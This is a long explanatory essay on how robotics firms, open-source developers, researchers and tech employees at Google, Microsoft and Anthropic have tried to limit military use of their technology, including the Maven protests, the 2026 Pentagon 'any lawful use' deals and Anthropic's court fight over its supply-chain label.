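In October 2022, six robotics organisations (Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree) pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose mobile robots or the software behind them, and not to support others in doing so. In the full text, available in ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, they also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk. They said they had no objection to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

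Ghost Robotics, an American maker of robot dogs for the military, did not sign. A year earlier, one of its robots had appeared at an army trade show carrying another company's rifle.

Unitree, a Chinese company, has since had the most trouble with the promise. Its robot dogs are cheap. Martina, reporting for Reuters in August 2026, gives the price of its Go2 as $1,600, while Ghost Robotics charges more than $165,000 for its Vision 60. Kharon, a firm that investigates companies' links to governments and militaries, traced several cases of Unitree's robots carrying weapons in 2025. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *China’s newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* that an armed version of Unitree's AS2-W appeared in joint military drills in Mongolia in 2026.

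| Date | Unitree robot | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Go1 | US Marines attached a rocket launcher for remote firing |
| May 2024 | B1 | Chinese state television showed one firing a rifle in an exercise with Cambodia |
| April 2025 | Go2 | A Chinese army video showed one shooting at a target beside running soldiers |
| July 2025 | Two robot dogs | One carried a rifle and the other fired a rocket in military training at a Chinese college |
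| Summer 2026 | AS2-W | An armed version appeared in drills in Mongolia |

DW found that one such video, a widely shared clip of Unitree's humanoid robots at target practice, was AI-generated.

Unitree denies responsibility for military use of its robots. After the 2024 exercise, its marketing manager said the company had learned of the video online and couldn't control what buyers did, but was thinking about how to prohibit military use, according to *China's robotic dogs still a novelty to most*. In August 2025, the company said third parties had made all the military modifications. Sun (2026) thinks this isn't really a lie, arguing in *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers* that subsidies, university purchases and official appointments draw successful Chinese companies into military work without anyone ordering them to.

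This explanation doesn't fully excuse Unitree, because it had also promised to review its customers. In December 2022, two months after the promise, North University of China recorded that it was buying Unitree equipment for "weapon science and technology". Kharon found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers held licences for classified defence research or manufacturing. Unitree says it has no business with military-affiliated parties, which is hard to reconcile with these sales unless it defines military affiliation narrowly.

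There is no public evidence that Unitree itself mounted a weapon on a robot, so it may have kept the main part of its promise. It seems to have done much worse at reviewing its customers. A company that sold 18,000 robot dogs last year can't question every buyer closely, but it could have looked into universities known for weapons research. Outsiders may never learn how much Unitree knew, because Chinese rules introduced in 2025 restrict what companies can publish about the military.

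### What the Chinese army could use instead

Even if Unitree had kept its robots out of military hands, China's army would have had other suppliers. Michigan Tech's *leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) noted that within two months of the promise, another Chinese company had shown a robot dog that carried a machine gun and could be dropped into place by a drone. A subsidiary of a state-owned arms group now makes the "Robot Wolf", which can carry small missiles and grenade launchers. In a 2026 investigation, Kharon described state television footage of the latest version, which reportedly finds and aims at targets on its own but leaves a person to decide whether to fire.

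The promise might still have delayed armed robots or made them more expensive if Unitree had enforced it. In 2023, the US Army got permission to buy two Go2s because it couldn't find enough American robots of satisfactory quality. Armies experimenting with robot dogs benefit from a cheap model they can afford to break.

Unitree's designs also show how little control research funders have over how their research is used. Martina found that the designs drew on work funded by the US military, including a small MIT robot called Mini Cheetah. Ben Katz, who helped develop it, described its motor units in a published thesis, and within six months Chinese companies were selling copies of them online. The US Army had wanted to advance American robotics, but the published results helped Unitree build robots that later appeared with Chinese soldiers. Surveillance patents similarly draw on published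 computer vision research.

None of the American researchers who spoke to Martina wanted to keep such work secret. Katz had decided not to manufacture the motors because he thought there was no market for them, and he said the cheap copies had helped robotics advance.

### ArduPilot and the strike on Russian bombers

Open Robotics had a further difficulty with the 2022 promise because anyone can use its Robot Operating System for free. The US Army has developed a military version. This difficulty became much more visible in June 2025, when Ukraine attacked Russia's bomber fleet.

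ArduPilot is free software that flies drones. Many times a second, it reads a drone's motion sensors and satellite position and adjusts the motors to keep the drone level, hold it in place or take it along a route. Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, started the project in 2007 with other hobbyists, including Jordi Muñoz and Jason Short. Volunteers have since adapted it for boats, submarines and farm vehicles, and people use it for mapping and for search and rescue.

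On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones from trucks it had smuggled close to Russian airbases. Ukraine said the drones hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20. Pilots steered the drones over mobile phone networks, where the signal can lag or drop out, so software that could keep the drones stable was especially useful. The security service said some drones lost their signal and finished the flight using AI.

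The next day, the news site 404 Media reported that the drones had used ArduPilot. Anderson had recognised the software in the footage and wrote on LinkedIn that it was "launched from my basement 18 years ago", adding "Crazy." Short replied to Anderson on X that he would never have predicted this outcome and had "just wanted to make flying robots". They sounded astonished, and neither condemned the attack in these posts.

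ArduPilot's code of conduct commits its developers not to knowingly help anyone weaponise a vehicle that runs the software. They can refuse to answer a weapon maker's questions, reject code written for dropping bombs, and ban people from their forums.

ArduPilot's developers can't stop anyone from using the software. Its licence, the GNU General Public License, lets anyone run and change the program for any purpose, and forbids people who pass it on from adding further restrictions. To prohibit military use, the developers would need a new licence and the agreement of hundreds of contributors who own parts of the code. Even then, everyone could keep using the versions already published under the old licence. Ukraine's engineers had the code and the manuals, so they didn't need the developers' help.

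A ban on military use would probably not have prevented the attack even if Ukraine had obeyed it, because another free autopilot, PX4, does much the same job under a licence with even fewer conditions. PX4's creator, Lorenz Meier, took a very different view of military work and co-founded Auterion, which sells drone software to armed forces. In 2025, Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits for strike drones under a Pentagon contract.

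The hobbyists probably influenced the war more by making autopilots cheap and easy to adapt years before it began than through their rule. Without ArduPilot and PX4, Ukraine might have needed much longer to build so many drones.

### Joseph Redmon and YOLO

Joseph Redmon went further than ArduPilot's developers and gave up the work. As a graduate student at the University of Washington, he led the development of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a program that finds and labels objects in images. Earlier programs typically examined hundreds or thousands of regions of an image separately. YOLO passes the whole image through a neural network once to predict all the objects and their positions. The first version, released in 2015, could process 45 images a second, fast enough for live video.

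In February 2020, Redmon wrote on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer vision research because of its effects. He had loved the work, but "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore". He wrote this in a discussion about the impact statements that NeurIPS had just begun to require.

YOLO's development hardly paused. In April, Alexey Bochkovskiy, who already maintained a popular version of Redmon's code, and two colleagues published YOLOv4, which was faster and more accurate than Redmon's last version. The company Ultralytics released YOLOv5 in June. Other teams, including researchers at the Chinese delivery company Meituan and at Tsinghua University, have produced later versions under the same name. Researchers have published many papers on training YOLO to spot tanks and other military vehicles from the air.

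Redmon invented YOLO, but by 2020 he was easy to replace because thousands of people understood the method and could improve it. His skills may have been rare in 2015, and he might have delayed the technology if he had left before publishing it, though other fast detectors appeared within months of the first version.

Redmon had raised the problem before he left. In the 2018 paper on YOLOv3, he and his adviser, Ali Farhadi, asked what people would do with such detectors, worried about surveillance and military use, and said researchers had a responsibility to consider the harm. Redmon also disclosed there that the US Navy's research office and Google were funding him. He and Farhadi still released the new version's code under terms that let anyone do whatever they liked with it.

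## Staff protest against military contracts at Google and Microsoft

Joseph Redmon quit on his own when he gave up computer vision research, and other people continued it. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested together against using similar software to analyse drone video for the Pentagon, and the company gave up the contract. Google has since returned to military work, and in 2026 it signed a much broader agreement over its staff's objections.

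### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. The project's software was meant to speed up the work by "automatically classifying images of objects and people", according to The Week's *Project Maven*. Google called its part non-offensive because the software only flagged images for a person to review. Employees who objected thought the same analysis could help the military choose whom to kill.

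Google's role became public in March 2018. By early April, about 3,000 employees had signed a letter telling Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that the company "should not be in the business of war". They wanted him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for warfare. By mid-May, more than 4,000 had signed, and about a dozen employees had resigned.

On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the Maven contract when it ended in 2019. The news site Gizmodo reported that she called the backlash terrible for the company and said Google would not choose to take on Maven now. This is strong evidence that the protest mattered, because the executive responsible for the contract cited the backlash as a reason at the time. Google also had a commercial reason to keep the contract, since leaked emails showed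 that managers had expected the work to grow into a much larger business.

A week later, Google published its AI Principles. The company promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It said it would continue to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

In October, Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new principles and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. Staff may have contributed to the lack of certifications too. Bloomberg reported that nine influential engineers had refused earlier that year to build an "air gap", which separates a customer's computers from all outside networks. Secret military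 work often requires one. Managers postponed the feature, but Google has since built it, so the engineers delayed it by a few years.

### Who did the work instead

Other companies took over Google's part of Maven. Amazon and Microsoft did some of the work as subcontractors, the weapons company Anduril joined, and Palantir became the main supplier. In 2024, Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion.

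Maven, which began by labelling drone video, now combines video with satellite images and other data, and helps officers choose targets and weapons. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that an American army corps using Maven needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken about 2,000 in the Iraq war. American forces used Maven to find targets in Iraq and Syria in 2024, and in the war with Iran in 2026.

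Google's employees therefore changed what Google did, but they probably didn't stop the use they objected to. Google's departure may have delayed Maven, though there is little public evidence of a long delay. The work went to companies whose staff were less likely to object, especially Palantir, which was founded to work for intelligence agencies.

Google didn't stay out of Pentagon cloud contracts for long. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 after a long legal dispute between its suppliers, and in December 2022 it split a replacement contract worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

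### Project Nimbus and the end of the promise

In 2021, Google and Amazon also signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Breese (2026) explains in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that the contract barred both companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular government bodies. This is an example of the no-cancellation clauses that Abdalla describes.

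Google has said that Nimbus is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Training materials leaked in 2022 showed that Google's AI tools, including face detection and object tracking, were available to Israeli government departments, among them the defence ministry. Both claims can be true, since a tool can be available to a ministry without being designed for its classified work, but neither establishes what the ministry did with the tools.

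Staff had protested against Nimbus since 2021, and the protests grew after the war in Gaza began. In April 2024, employees occupied offices in New York and California, including the office of Thomas Kurian, who had replaced Greene. Police arrested nine of them, and Google dismissed about 50 employees within a week. The company said those dismissed had disrupted colleagues' work. Some of them said they had only watched or talked to the protesters.

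In May 2024, nearly 200 employees at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, signed a letter asking managers to investigate whether military customers were using DeepMind's technology, and to create a new body to oversee such use. By August, Google had taken no decisive action, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed its 2018 promises about weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together. The company now weighs each project's likely benefits against its risks. An employee who could once point to a category of work that Google had ruled out now has to argue that managers have weighed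 a project wrongly, often without knowing the project's details.

### The 2026 agreement

In January 2026, the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept an "any lawful use" clause, which lets a government customer use an AI system for anything the law allows. When news spread in April that Google was close to agreeing, more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse. According to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), they argued that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes. They asked Google to reject all classified work because they saw no other way to be sure that the company would not become associated with harmful uses. More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

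Google signed the agreement at about the time the letter became public. According to Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), the agreement names two uses that Google's AI "is not intended for": mass surveillance inside the United States, and autonomous weapons that people don't properly supervise. It adds that the AI "should not be used" in these ways. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't oblige the Pentagon to do anything. One of them, Charlie Bullock, said that Google has to remove a safety filter if it blocks a lawful use that the government wants.

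Other limits on military AI may also be hard to enforce. Lawfare notes that the Pentagon seems to have made many of its AI deals outside the normal rules for federal contracts. In such deals, the only restrictions are those the two sides negotiate, and they choose how to settle disputes.

Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the American military and would continue to do so. It did not announce the agreement internally, and one DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about either the deal or the letter. About 1,000 people had signed the letter by early May.

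### Alex Turner's attempt from inside

Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, spent months trying to prevent the agreement. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, his detailed account of the attempt, he reasons that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned, but might care about losing a few people it couldn't replace. He focused on one of them, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models. Dean had also signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons.

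Turner preferred one very valuable person to a group because managers can split a group. If ten senior researchers threaten to leave, the company can offer some of them large bonuses to stay, and the rest will doubt that leaving would matter.

About 250 colleagues signed a private petition asking Dean to oppose the deal. In March, at the suggestion of Turner and others, Dean signed a legal brief supporting the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop limits on military use and was suing the Pentagon over its response. Turner then brought Dean a 25-page plan for Google's government contracts, later published as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. The plan ruled out targeting without human control and untargeted profiling of people, but allowed uses such as missile defence. A seven-member review body, with two seats for the cloud division, would advise on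 contracts and could delay them by up to ten days. Executives could overrule the body, but a yearly report to AI staff would disclose it.

Dean didn't take up Turner's suggestion to lead the review body. In April, Turner sent the plan directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. One of them referred him to junior colleagues, who liked the plan but expected an answer to take months. Google signed the Pentagon deal before Turner got an answer.

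Throughout March, senior managers had assured Turner that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not accept an "any lawful use" clause. They may have believed this, but they were wrong. Managers also reassured staff that the Pentagon would get only API access, meaning its software would send requests to Google's model without receiving the model itself. Turner thinks this offers little protection, because a classified system would probably run on isolated servers where Google couldn't see the requests.

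Hassabis defended the company, saying that it had to work with democratic governments and that "nothing's changed about our principles". In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner points out that Hassabis had himself announced the removal of the promises on weapons and surveillance. When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they made it a condition that its technology would not be used for military or intelligence purposes. Hassabis later told a biographer that he had come to prefer a seat at the table to formal safeguards. Turner replies that having this seat did not secure any binding limit in the 2026 agreement.

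Turner is less convincing about Dean. He guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because a threat should have produced at least some binding terms. But Pichai could have refused to give way, or the Pentagon could have rejected any limits. Dean left Google in August to found a company with three colleagues, and Turner says Pichai tried to persuade him to stay. Nobody has publicly tied the departure to the Pentagon deal. It also doesn't show whether Turner's plan would have worked, because the plan depended on Dean threatening to leave before Google signed.

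The campaign may still have had a small effect on the Pentagon. In March, the New York Times reported that some officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven in 2018, and that the brief supporting Anthropic had added to their doubts. Turner had recruited Dean and eight of the 18 DeepMind employees who signed the brief. Belfield suggested in 2020 that the Maven protest might have permanently complicated Google's relationship with the military, and the Times report supports that view. But the officials' doubts did not prevent the deal. They may even have led Google to accept weaker limits to prove it was reliable, though no published evidence shows this.

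Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his plan even if Google had adopted it. Google could then have walked away, but other companies would still have supplied the military. He mentions that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, so the company may still turn down work obviously meant for weapons. Reviewers have much less to object to in a general agreement, because they don't know what the military will do with the model.

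### The people who left

Belfield quotes Hassabis advising AI researchers who disliked a company's conduct to "vote with their feet". Several Google employees did so in 2026. Turner left on 9 June without another job. René Mayrhofer, a director in Android security who calls himself a pacifist, resigned around the same time and told colleagues that management had lost its moral compass. He also objected to Google's retreat from its environmental commitments, as eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026) reports.

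Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her team about Nimbus and asked to discuss it at a meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels. She told Breese that the company deleted the ones containing the word "genocide" for breaking its rules on aggressive language.

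Liguori stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October 2026. In a letter quoted in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she urged colleagues to "stay human" and said she no longer believed the company's technology would benefit society overall.

None of these departures changed the agreement. Mayrhofer worked on phone security and Liguori on electricity grids, so neither could have delayed military work by leaving. Their resignations could matter only by influencing colleagues, customers or the public, and Liguori had some success at this. She criticised Google openly although her contract banned her for life from disparaging the company. In early November, DeepMind researchers demanded that Google remove such clauses, according to International Business Times' *Google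 AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). That same week, an executive told British staff that Google would not enforce the ban against former employees who criticised it. Liguori and her colleagues thus made it safer to speak about the contracts.

The resignations may also have made it harder for Google to keep researchers. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the dispute over defence contracts was one of several reasons people inside DeepMind doubted the company's direction, along with delayed models and the loss of prominent colleagues. With several causes at once, nobody can say how much talent Google lost because of the Pentagon deal.

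### What the press added at Microsoft

Microsoft gave in to a protest in 2025, a year after Google fired its own protesters. A staff group called No Azure for Apartheid had objected for more than a year to Microsoft's work for the Israeli military. Its members interrupted the company's fiftieth anniversary event in April 2025. In May, Microsoft said that reviews had found no evidence of the Israeli military using its technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers. In August, members of the group camped at Microsoft's headquarters and occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired several of the protesters.

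On 6 August, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September, Smith announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft's other work for the Israeli military continued.

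Smith thanked the Guardian and explained that its reporters had information Microsoft could not get itself, because the company had promised not to look at customers' data. Protesters had asked Microsoft to stop supplying an army whose conduct they condemned, and managers could treat that request as a political opinion. The reporters, however, described a specific use that broke Microsoft's terms, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. If Microsoft had ignored this, it would have shown customers that it did not enforce its terms.

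The timing suggests that the article prompted the investigation. Microsoft made its decision seven weeks after the article appeared, following more than a year of protest with little result. But staff may have contributed to the article, which drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people at the company. The occupations that August also made it harder for managers to wait for attention to fade. Without the protests, Microsoft might have investigated more slowly or cut off less, though it would probably still have had to respond.

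As with Maven, the customer could turn to other companies. The Guardian's sources said that Unit 8200 moved the recordings soon after the article appeared and planned to store them with Amazon. If so, Microsoft's decision briefly interrupted the surveillance and moved it to a rival. Amazon's Nimbus contract made a similar protest less likely to succeed there.

### Defence work as a duty

Many people in the industry think employees should welcome military work. Robert Work, who set up Maven when he was deputy secretary of defense, argued in 2018 that the same analysis of drone video could save the lives of American soldiers and their allies. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, warned that the country would be in trouble if large technology companies refused to work with the Pentagon. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, and Nicholas Zamiska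 argue that Silicon Valley owes its success to the American state, so its engineers have an obligation to help defend the country. Senior technologists from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir joined the Army Reserve as part-time officers in June 2025.

Some of these arguments are about who should decide how the technology is used. When Microsoft employees asked the company in 2019 to stop making headsets for American soldiers, chief executive Satya Nadella answered that it would not withhold technology from institutions that people had elected to protect their freedom. On this view, an engineer who blocks a weapon is overruling voters. Google employees reply that the law has not caught up with AI. Legal experts told Nolan, for example, that American agencies can lawfully buy people's data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which amounts to mass surveillance. A promise to obey the law would not prevent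 this.

The argument from duty also assumes that Google was hard to replace, since otherwise its refusal would not have endangered the country. But Maven grew into a central part of the American military without Google. A stronger version of the argument is that the country needs the best models and only a few companies can build them. Even this supports working with the military in general more than accepting every lawful use. Turner's plan would have let Google help with missile defence, and he signed the April letter although he thought its demand to refuse all classified work went too far.

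### Why 2018 and 2026 ended differently

| | Google, 2018 | Microsoft, 2025 | Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Pentagon | Israeli military | Pentagon |
| Staff protest | Over 4,000 signatures, about a dozen resignations | Petitions, occupations and interrupted events | About 1,000 signatures, several resignations |
| What staff knew | A specific project | A specific use, from press reports | Broad terms, with the uses secret |
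| Company's decision | Let the contract end | Cut some services | Signed and defended the deal |
| Customer's alternatives | Palantir and others | Reportedly Amazon | At least six other companies |

Google went back to military work before its large layoffs, which began in 2023. It signed Nimbus and sought a new Pentagon cloud contract in 2021, when technology companies were competing fiercely for staff. The most common explanation, that technology workers have become easier to replace, is probably true of ordinary engineers but doesn't explain why Google went back. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened staff and that companies hope AI will replace some engineers.

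The best researchers are also still scarce. In 2024, Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, a leading AI researcher, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that he was leaving again. DeepMind has made some departing employees in Britain wait up to a year before joining a rival, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). Because they are hard to replace, a few top researchers may still have as much leverage as thousands of employees had in 2018, but no group of them is known to have used it against the Pentagon deal.

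Fewer employees also protested. About 5% of the roughly 85,000 employees at Google's parent company signed in 2018, compared with about 0.5% of roughly 190,000 in 2026. Staff may object less than before, partly because most joined after Google had returned to military work. But the 2026 letter came only days before the deal, and many people never heard of it. The Maven protesters had months to organise against a contract that was due for renewal.

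Google caused part of this difference. Laura Nolan says that after Maven the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. It also pushed out critics. Fortune (2021) reports that Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's AI ethics team, lost their jobs after a dispute over a critical research paper, although the company said Gebru had resigned. The 2024 dismissals probably frightened others, but fear can't be the whole explanation, because more than 20 senior managers signed openly in 2026, and Microsoft gave way in 2025 although it had dismissed protesters too.

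Politics fits the evidence better. Google risked some revenue and criticism when it dropped Maven. By 2026, the government had shown that it would punish a company for refusing its terms, and Turner notes that Google depended on government contracts and faced antitrust cases brought by the Justice Department. The two Microsoft protests also support this explanation, since the company refused to stop work on headsets for American soldiers in 2019 but cut services to a foreign army in 2025. However, the press had reported evidence of a broken rule only in the second case, so politics may not be the only reason for the difference. Fear of the government also can't explain Google's decisions in 2021, which suggest that its executives had wanted military customers for years.

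Competition helps explain the effect of Google's decision more than the decision itself. Google dropped Maven even though the Pentagon already had other suppliers in 2018. Fortune (2018) reported that a petition by technology workers that year named Amazon, Microsoft and IBM as well as Google. By May 2026, seven companies had accepted "lawful use" terms, according to Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026), so Google could present its own deal as normal. Turner thinks that an earlier show of independence might have let Google form a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic, but he accepts that Elon Musk's xAI would still have supplied the Pentagon.

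## AI companies founded on safety motives, and Anthropic's limits on military use

Google's employees had to win over executives who wanted military customers. Founders start with more power because they choose the first investors, write the company's rules and hire its staff. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who thought advanced AI could be catastrophic and wanted to build it more carefully than others would. All three are now frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models.

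### What the founders promised

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. A year later, Legg called AI the number one risk of the century. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, Google agreed to an ethics board as well as the ban on military use. Google never publicly named the board's members. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021. The board and the ban both depended on Google keeping its word, and neither stopped it from signing the Pentagon agreement in 2026.

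Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015, so it would not have to earn money for investors. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. Computing power turned out to be very expensive, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm. It capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and left the non-profit's board in charge.

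In November 2023, that board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. This may be the most successful use of staff leverage in AI, and it was against the directors whose job was to put the mission before profit. Many of the employees also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares. In October 2025, OpenAI removed the caps on returns and turned its business into a public-benefit corporation. The non-profit kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint directors, but the events of 2023 suggest that it would struggle to use this power against the wishes of staff and investors.

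Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a company that took safety more seriously. Anthropic too is a public-benefit corporation. Directors of such a company may weigh its public purpose against profit, but only shareholders can sue them for neglecting that purpose. Anthropic therefore added a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. The trust has not publicly overruled shareholders. Their number grew on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever.

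In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped this important commitment in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one company would achieve little while its rivals carried on.

### Careful builders or extra racers

Defenders of these companies argue that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so careful people should be among the leaders. Some physicists reasoned the same way about the atomic bomb. A leading company can test safety methods on the best models, and its rivals may copy its rules. Anthropic's 2023 policy tied stronger safeguards to more capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within eight months.

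Critics answer that each careful company has added another competitor. In 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders later lost confidence in OpenAI. These judgments may have been right, but the companies also gave one another a reason to hurry.

Sometimes the same piece of work supports both views. In 2017, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on human judgements. People compare two outputs and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the system learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. The researchers wanted AI to do what people intend. The method made language models more helpful and less offensive, but it also helped turn them into ChatGPT, which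 set off the commercial race.

Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude, its main model, by the spring of 2022 but didn't release it, partly to avoid speeding up the AI race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Holding Claude back may have delayed the race by a few months, but it couldn't prevent it.

OpenAI probably did more than Anthropic to speed up AI development. Google had similar chatbots before ChatGPT and was in no hurry to release them, whereas Anthropic joined a race that would have gone on without it. But nobody can say how AI would have developed if either company had not existed. A limit on one use is easier to study, because the customer can go to other suppliers and outsiders can compare the suppliers' terms.

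### The contract and the refusal

Anthropic objected to less military work than its reputation might suggest. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 they had special versions called Claude Gov. Judge Rita Lin sets out the history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans.

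The Pentagon didn't object to these limits at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended this demand to all AI suppliers through an "any lawful use" clause. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept its bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

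Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two bans on different grounds. He argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to kill people without human control, an engineering judgement that a better model could overturn. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for AI, which can learn far more from data about Americans than earlier tools could, a concern that grows as models improve.

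The capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January added to the tension. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

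On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He also said the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second implies that it is essential.

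Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it asked for. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract, saying "I think we are very close here." Formal notice of the label reached Anthropic the same day.

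The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, while Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least twenty times as much. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it. These are Anthropic's own figures. The label did not ruin Anthropic, which had a record flotation in November, but a smaller company might not have survived the same treatment.

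### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on sensitive military systems | A 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who might "manipulate" a product |
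| First decision | Blocked the measures, 26 March | Refused to suspend the label, 8 April |
| Why the court thought the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Main ruling | Label unlawful, 27 August | Label upheld by 2 votes to 1, 25 September |

The courts disagreed partly because the definitions differ, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But they also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years, and that nobody there had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. She also doubted that officials who feared sabotage would have kept negotiating, or discussed using Mythos, Anthropic's newer model, for other sensitive work.

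The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. It dropped this argument after Anthropic showed that it had no access to the deployed models. It then argued that Anthropic might hide limits in a later version. Lin noted that the Pentagon had itself admitted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are obscure. A company that accepted every lawful use could also hide something in its next model, so agreeing to those terms wouldn't remove this risk.

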